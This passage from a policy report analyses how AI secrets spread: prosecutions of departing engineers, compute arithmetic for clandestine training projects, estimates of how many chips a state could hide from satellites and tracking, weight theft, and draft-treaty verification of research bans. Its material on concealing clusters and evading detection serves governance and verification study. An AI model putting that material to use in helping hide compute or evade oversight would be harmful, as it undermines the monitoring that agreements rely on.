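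On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. By comparison, the Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area employer, received 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to a single count of theft. Gong's files, however, included technology for detecting missile launches.

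Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may appeal the acquittal, but the Justice Department had not said whether it would when The Next Web published *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a business that one of the funds owns. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government did not have to prove the intent that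 Chhabria had found lacking. MiraclePlus is still an odd target, because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the incubator as well as Google.

### The Alfozan case at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is presumed innocent and has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Chhabria has set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

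Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors have not said why he might have wanted the recordings. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and the charge does not allege that a foreign government directed him. OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

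Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia came up in arguments over whether he might flee before trial. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. They also said that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. The defense answered that the family had bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was close to becoming a US citizen.

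On 24 November a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis to assume their investigation was complete. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

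Until the trial, the case is weak evidence about how AI secrets leave a company. Even if the account of the messages is accurate, joining a foreign AI venture is a lawful career move, and in this case unvested stock was a reason to stay.

### Former ASML engineers in China

Chipmaking offers a closer parallel to the nuclear cases, because a state has recruited people from a foreign company for a secret national program. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips. Export controls bar it from selling them to China.

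In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Some recruits worked under false names, and signing bonuses for experts from abroad were worth several hundred thousand dollars.

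Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check most of these details. If the details are right, the engineers probably saved China a good deal of time, since ASML took nearly two decades to go from a first prototype to commercial production. But the Chinese team also had parts from older ASML machines to study, and it knew the method worked. It still had trouble matching the precise optical systems that ASML buys from a German supplier. As with Khan's centrifuges, experienced people could not replace the specialised firms that make the parts.

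### Researchers who left to found rivals

AI researchers change employers openly and often. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. At Ding's trial, assistant US attorney Casey Boome told the jury that it is no crime to leave Google and start a company in China.

The best-known departure is that of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. A year later, about three years after the company began, it had a model that matched or beat OpenAI's best public model on many standard tests. Elon Musk's xAI, which started in 2023 with researchers from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, took roughly two years to release a model that rivalled the leading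 ones.

A researcher from DeepMind and two from Meta founded the French company Mistral in the spring of 2023. By September it had released a small model that outperformed a Meta model nearly twice its size, though neither was among the most capable models of the day. All three founders had worked in Paris for American companies, so their know-how passed to a French company without anyone emigrating.

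These intervals are a poor guide to how fast a secret rival could move. The founders could hire openly, rent or buy chips, and raise very large sums, partly because of their reputations. The examples are also mostly successes. Inflection AI, which the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start in 2022, raised more than $1 billion, but in 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft.

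Some researchers have also moved to established companies in China. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Both companies already had large research teams and their own models, so it is hard to separate what one newcomer added from what the team would have done anyway.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, shows that a rival may not need many people with foreign experience. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI had publicly available the month before. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any American affiliation.

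DeepSeek relied much less on foreign training than the nuclear states Carrigan studied, perhaps because China's universities were already strong and AI researchers publish so much. But the Hoover figures only count people, and a few experienced researchers could have mattered more than their number suggests. The figures also don't trace where ideas came from. DeepSeek's staff could read Western papers and study openly released models, much as centrifuge builders used Zippe's 1960 report. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, which would be a way to acquire know-how without recruiting anyone.

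### Predicted motives and the court record

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 report on lessons from the Manhattan Project spies, predicted that people would leak AI secrets out of nationalism, for money, or because they believed the technology should be open. Of these motives, money has the most support so far. Ding wanted a better job and then a company of his own, and Chhabria's order describes him as hoping to profit from the Chinese state. The bonuses Reuters reported suggest that China expected money to attract lithography experts.

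The evidence that nationalism motivated Ding is mixed. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities. Chhabria had to decide whether the evidence proved intent beyond reasonable doubt, so a historian could reasonably give it more weight than he did. But Ding was also asking the program for support, and applicants would be expected to mention the national interest. Khan's letter to Bhutto had a similar double purpose.

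In a private exchange, a Zhisuan employee compared their situation to the hardships of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who returned to China in 1955. Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here." He may have been embarrassed by the comparison or worried about leaving it in writing.

Belief in openness does not appear as a motive in either prosecution. The nearest example may be the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, when someone posted its weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Nobody has established who did it or why. A researcher who thinks AI should be open can usually act on that belief lawfully, by publishing or by joining a company that releases its weights, so this motive would rarely lead to a trial. The prediction also left out disagreement over safety, which was one reason Anthropic's founders gave for leaving OpenAI.

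Like espionage databases, court records include only people who were caught, and Ding was unusually easy to catch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features but that Ding had been more blatant, going on a "marketing spree" for the technology. Money may therefore seem a more common motive in these cases than it is among everyone who takes secrets. The cases also reflect prosecutors' priorities. The US Justice Department focused for years on Chinese espionage, while a researcher who took secrets to an allied country or another American company might face only a civil suit, or no legal action.

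## What a secret AI project would need besides a departing researcher

Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's supercomputers, but there is no sign that his start-up ever built one. Anyone who left a company or an international project to start a secret one would have a similar problem. Training a frontier model takes algorithmic insights, tacit skill, data, compute and a lot of expert labour, and one person can carry only some of these. A thief who gets hold of finished model weights can skip much of the work. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China might want to steal weights, algorithms, the tacit knowledge used in training, or chips. Lohn thought the motive was growing because the leading models had begun to give their owners a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity.

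### Algorithmic insights

Insights are the easiest input to carry because many can be explained in a conversation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI companies with trading firms in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). Several people at such firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thought many key AI secrets could be passed on just as quickly.

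Insights also lose their value quickly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. An insight that cuts the need by a factor of three is therefore worth about one year of the field's ordinary progress. A project without it could catch up by waiting, if other developers share what they find. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how small developers catch up with large ones, concedes that catching up would take much longer if leading companies kept their improvements secret. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading American companies had already stopped publishing their advances, which would keep a departing researcher's insights valuable for longer.

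A secret project could also make discoveries of its own. To estimate how much compute such discoveries take, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two models whose makers had published many details. He used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight older chips.

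Eight H100 chips draw about eight kilowatts, no more than a few electric ovens. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A small team with a good idea and a single server could therefore work undetected almost anywhere.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research takes. They count only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed ones and often the larger tests that showed an idea would still work in a bigger model. They also leave out discoveries that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept secret. The hardware used in the experiments became about 2.1 times more powerful each year, and if that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would probably waste less compute than the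 ones Barnett studied.

Finding an idea takes fewer resources than benefiting from it. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer used about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated its advantage at about 350-fold.

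The other improvement that grew with scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This and the transformer account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond their experiments, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. They also covered innovations only through 2023, before companies began to train models to reason at length.

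The transformer supports both findings. Its inventors needed only one machine, but the people who gained most from it had thousands of chips. Someone working in secret on a small cluster might not recognise such an idea, because its advantage would look modest in small tests. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A researcher from a frontier company is therefore particularly valuable to a secret project, because they can tell it which ideas survived large tests and which failed, when it lacks the resources to run those tests itself.

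Economists have usually written AI capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative in which scale matters more. Its formula is C = min(A, T) × T, which multiplies the compute by the smaller of A and T. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the project gets more chips. Under this formula, a small secret project whose algorithms were already past that point would gain nothing from a new algorithmic insight.

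The real world is probably less extreme. The same paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they kept building larger clusters. A project short of chips would look for different algorithms. DeepSeek may be an example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that did no better, and DeepSeek used the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so even this unusually efficient developer did not regard better engineering as a full replacement for compute.

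### Skill, data and weights

Tacit skill travels only with the person who has it. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer past a certain point with an older training method, and they note that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. Some techniques save little compute but keep long training runs from going wrong. An engineer who has watched large runs fail will know many such things. But frontier companies divide this work among specialists, so one departing engineer brings only part of the knowledge.

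A skill stays useful longer when it is less closely tied to one company's equipment. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* mentions innovations that work only with a firm's own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Ding's prospective employers worried that Google engineers' skills would be tied to Google's systems in the same way. More general skills, such as judging whether an experiment is worth running, probably last for years. A project without them can hire more people, study published reports or learn by trial and error, as most nuclear programs had to.

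Training data is easy to copy but bulky, so a carrier would more likely remember how a company chose and cleaned its data than take the data itself. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of public training sets in which most older ones were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the best was about ten times better. Knowing how to choose and clean data is thus worth roughly as much as a good algorithm. Public web pages and the output of other models can replace much of the text, but records of how customers use a model are harder to replace. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that developers will need customers' interactions to train powerful models, and a secret project has no customers.

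Model weights are the most valuable thing a thief could copy onto a drive. A copy does not deteriorate, but newer models soon overtake it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can lawfully download, are some months behind the frontier, so a thief who takes the weights of a leading public model gains little more than that head start.

Stealing a model's weights gains a rival more if the company has not released the model. Lohn pointed out in April 2026 that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But taking weights is harder than remembering an idea, because a company can restrict who may copy the file and watch for large transfers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the most capable attackers as state organisations with 1,000 or more staff, including hackers, surveillance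 experts and people who recruit human sources. Such an organisation might use an employee with access as one part of an operation that takes years, while a researcher acting alone has no such support.

### How long a training run would take

Compute is the input that a departing researcher cannot carry at all. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

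Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a secret project has 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent utilization. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days, and one of 10²⁷ takes almost eight years. If a carrier brings an insight that cuts the required operations to a third, the runs take about 96 days and 2.6 years.

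The comparison with current models is less certain because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of about 4.1 times a year for the compute used to train notable models. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take at least 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest run in roughly late 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips. Over 90 days, at the same speed and utilization, they would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

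| Training run | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips and a threefold insight | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips and a threefold insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 290 days | 96 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 290 days | 96 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (extrapolated for late 2026) | 10 years | 3.4 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 7.8 × 10²⁷ (projected for about late 2027) | 62 years | 21 years | 6.2 years | 2.1 years |

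If a departing researcher brings an insight that cuts the computation needed for training by two-thirds, a project with 100,000 chips could train a model at the current frontier in four months instead of a year. A project with 10,000 chips would still need more than three years, and few governments would wait that long for one training run while their rivals advanced. A departing researcher is therefore most useful to a project that already has a large cluster.

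These assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a project that could train at that precision might take about half as long. But the table covers only one successful training run and leaves out earlier experiments, chip failures and the compute needed to use the model afterwards.

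A secret project may not need to match the frontier, though. It may want only a particular capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, and the compute required for a fixed capability falls over time. If it falls threefold a year, a training run that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. A project with 10,000 chips could wait two years, train for eleven months, and finish five years before an identical project that started immediately. This works only if researchers elsewhere keep improving algorithms, the improvements reach the project, and the improvements help on a cluster of that size. Gundlach's results make the last condition doubtful.

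### How large a hidden cluster could be

The size of the cluster is decisive in this example, and two groups published estimates in 2026 of how large a cluster a state could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what outsiders can see. About 10,000 H100 equivalents draw 10 megawatts. To remove the heat, a data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. A program that searches satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

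Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 chips are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for as a rough ceiling on how many could be hidden. Their 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

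A million hidden chips would be a cluster on the scale of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A state could hardly hide a cluster that size in one place, so it would have to spread the chips over many sites and train across slow connections. The ceiling also counts chips with unknown owners, most of which probably belong to ordinary companies.

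The second estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a plan in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan involves an agreement between the United States and China. The estimate, from a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres.

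These estimates differ mainly over how much compute there will be when hiding starts. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million is less than 1 percent of that. Its range, taken as a share of the roughly 20 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, would give between 20,000 and 280,000. This difference matters a great deal because 1.5 million chips could complete the run in the last row of the table in about five months without any insight from a carrier.

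Smugglers can move chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. But evading export controls is easier than hiding a cluster. A smuggler has to deceive a seller and a customs office, but the buyer can then run the chips openly in an ordinary Chinese data centre. Indictments and press reports document nearly 300,000 of the smuggled chips, so much of the smuggling did not stay secret.

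Public knowledge of data centres is also improving. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI catalogue of large sites that covered 15 percent of frontier chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as a possible hiding place. Data centres there might escape satellites, but nobody has shown that they are practical for training frontier models.

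Unless an agreement obliges states to account for their chips, a government would not need a hidden building to train a secret model. It could use a data centre that everybody knows about and conceal only what the chips were doing.

### The argument from scale

If bigger clusters drive AI progress, spies and departing researchers matter less than they did in the nuclear age. On this view, companies already know the basic method and get better models mainly by applying more compute to it, so someone like Fuchs would have no equivalent of the implosion design to hand over. A rival would need enough chips to use what he knew, and with enough chips it would succeed without him.

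*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical support for the importance of compute. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from advantages particular to each company. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Between the best model at the start of the period and the best at the end, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed only a factor of 7.5.

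The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to predict that a hidden project would progress slowly. In one branch of its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the rest of the world uses around 100 million for AI research and development.

This argument is weakest on engineering. Mertens and colleagues measured how much compute each developer used and attributed the resulting gains to compute. But a company cannot train one model on tens of thousands of chips unless its engineers know how to connect them, divide the work and recover from failures. So some of the benefit of scale comes from know-how of the sort that Ding's files described. An engineer from a frontier company might be very valuable to a state with plenty of chips and little experience.

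Secrets also matter more to developers with less compute, and a clandestine project would probably be one of them. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. The companies' advantages include good data and the use of larger models as teachers, so some of them would be hard for one person to carry. Even within the same company, efficiency differed by a factor of about 41 between the best and worst tenths of models. This suggests that even people who hold the secrets cannot always repeat their best results, although the figure also reflects models built for different purposes.

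Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness estimated that the secrets American companies would develop over the following years could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. In the worked example, a tenfold saving would cut the run of 10²⁷ operations on 10,000 chips from almost eight years to about 290 days, so a secret project's prospects depend heavily on whether he was right. The move to reasoning models is some evidence for his estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. But DeepSeek, with mostly home-trained staff, had a competitive reasoning model within months of OpenAI's, and open-weight models now trail the frontier by some months. Either the important secrets have leaked or other teams can rediscover them, and in both cases a researcher who brings them to a new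 project saves it months more often than years.

### AI agents in place of a team

Even with chips and good ideas, a secret project needs people to write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Khan's enrichment project was also secret, but a government paid for it and gave him his own laboratory. Someone who wanted to hide an AI project would have to approach a small group of specialists, and others might notice their absence from public life. Each recruit could also reveal the project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know.

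AI agents could reduce that number. Scher wrote in 2026 that frontier companies were working to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. Humans were still important, but Scher thought the balance would probably shift a good deal within the next several years. By the time any international agreement takes effect, Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

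For most purposes, a stolen model saves its new owner a few months, but a model that can do AI research would also do the work of the staff that the departing researcher could not bring. Aschenbrenner said the theft of such a model was the scenario that most kept him up at night, because a country that had been far behind could use it to automate its own research at once. Open-weight models offer the same help legally, but later. The AI Futures Project concludes that secret projects become much more worrying if governments reach an agreement only after AI has largely automated the work of programmers.

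AI agents that automate research would still need chips to run on and to carry out the experiments they design, and chips running agents can't be used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies its formula to this case and finds that automated research might produce a leap in the quality of algorithms, but if the new algorithms help only at large scale, capability would not leap until the project had accumulated enough compute. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and that studies of automated research disagree about it.

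Automation most likely makes labour less of an obstacle to a secret project and compute more of one. In late 2026, agents can probably replace many of the programmers such a project would otherwise have to recruit. They are less likely to replace the few people who decide what to try, since companies with better models and far more chips still rely on humans for part of this work. For now, an experienced researcher with agents could more plausibly found a secret project than the same researcher could a few years ago, while agents without such a person are less of a threat. If Scher is right about the coming years, the researcher will become less important as access to model weights becomes more important.

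### Chips and fissile material

People who write about controlling AI often compare chips with fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Chips appeal as a target because, unlike ideas and data, they are physical objects that few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret project could not produce its own frontier chips today, just as Pakistan could not have produced a bomb from drawings alone.

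The comparison is weaker for detection. A running cluster of 10,000 chips has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, whereas a small centrifuge plant uses little power and looks like any other workshop. A frontier-sized AI project may therefore be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, though a small research cluster is much harder to find than either. Hatz cites the argument that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, but that is true of a crate of chips rather than a large running cluster.

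A bomb also needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and a state with half that amount cannot build one. Training an AI model has no such cut-off, because a project with half the chips can train the same model in twice the time and then reuse the chips for the next one. The amount of fissile material in a basic bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A limit on chips that is strict enough today will be too loose in a few years unless governments tighten it or algorithms stop improving.

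The largest difference from the nuclear cases is that developers can copy a finished model. Hatz reports that, according to one group of researchers, releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Khan's customers each had to enrich their own uranium, whereas someone with the weights of a capable model can give copies to others.

Many of the works in Hatz's review recognise such differences. Critics of the analogy add that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful despite such differences, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair reason to study the history, but it does not support using nuclear figures to make predictions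 about AI. Holloway thought spies saved the Soviet Union two or three years, but the Soviet program had to build reactors and chemical plants. An AI project that already has its chips could use a stolen idea within weeks, and might have found the same idea in a published paper a few months later.

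## What draft agreements propose for AI researchers who leave

A state that already has the chips could use a departing researcher's ideas within weeks, so rules that apply only after a leak would come too late. Several authors have drafted rules that would apply before a leak. No international agreement restricts AI research, so nobody has tested these rules on AI. The evidence consists of the drafts, precedents from other fields, and narrower restrictions that companies and governments already use.

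### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, is the most detailed draft. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement would limit chips and training runs. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually make those limits ineffective.

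Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would let developers train it outside monitored sites. It also restricts research into better AI chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Member states must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI explains that the restrictions would still apply to people who go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state would risk arrest. Khan's case shows the limits of this threat, since Pakistan would not extradite him.

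Under Article IX of the draft treaty, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, explain the limits to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, and the treaty's staff could track where they work, even after they leave a company. The drafters cite as a precedent the Moscow center that paid Soviet weapons scientists, although the center's auditors could not show that it had changed anyone's intentions.

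Article X protects people who report secret projects in good faith. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and it obliges member states to offer asylum to them and their families. A credible report can lead to an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but only if the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

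### How many people matter

Whether the plan is practical depends on how many people these agencies would have to follow. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on six models and got 2,708, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. Some companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think only hundreds of people are critical. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model.

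The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes each person has one interview a year and each interviewer conducts 100.

| Group | Estimated number | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of major chip companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
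| People with basic technical AI skills | Millions to tens of millions | 100,000 for every 10 million people |

Two large governments could easily keep in touch with 5,000 people and could probably manage 70,000, but they could not follow millions without mass surveillance. If interviews wrongly raised suspicion about 1 percent of people each year, they would produce 50 false alarms among 5,000 people and 100,000 among 10 million.

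The right count depends on what the treaty has to prevent. Few people have carried out a frontier-scale training run, so the smaller numbers fit a treaty meant to prevent such runs. But about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips, which puts such work within reach of many academics. In the 2026 study of how to verify research restrictions, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Even that may be too low for an entirely new approach to AI, which a few people might develop on ordinary hardware.

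The smallest counts are also the most likely to change. Luan was describing people with an established reputation, but DeepSeek built competitive models with staff mostly trained in China. A state outside the treaty could train its own experts, and an agency that watched only today's leading researchers would miss them.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If the number of people fell in proportion, a cut to 1 percent would leave 700 of 70,000, more than three times as many as DeepSeek credited for V3. But they would be scattered, and most would have few chips.

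### Whistleblowers, interviews and attestations

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Many involve examining code, chips or records, but some depend on what people are willing to reveal. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective because they can check many kinds of claims and have strong precedents.

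Whistleblowers could reveal a secret AI project. Scher models rewards for them on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so other states would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

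For someone in an authoritarian state, asylum may matter more than money. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union, but the main refugee treaty might need an amendment to cover people who report AI projects. Asylum also helps only people who can leave the country. Igor Gouzenko defected with documents that exposed Allan Nunn May. Frits Veerman warned about Khan while still in his job and probably lost it as a result. The draft forbids such retaliation but cannot make officials act on a warning.

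Many AI staff might be willing to speak up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. But signing a statement alongside one's chief executive is much safer than exposing a secret state project, and the project could avoid hiring people who had signed.

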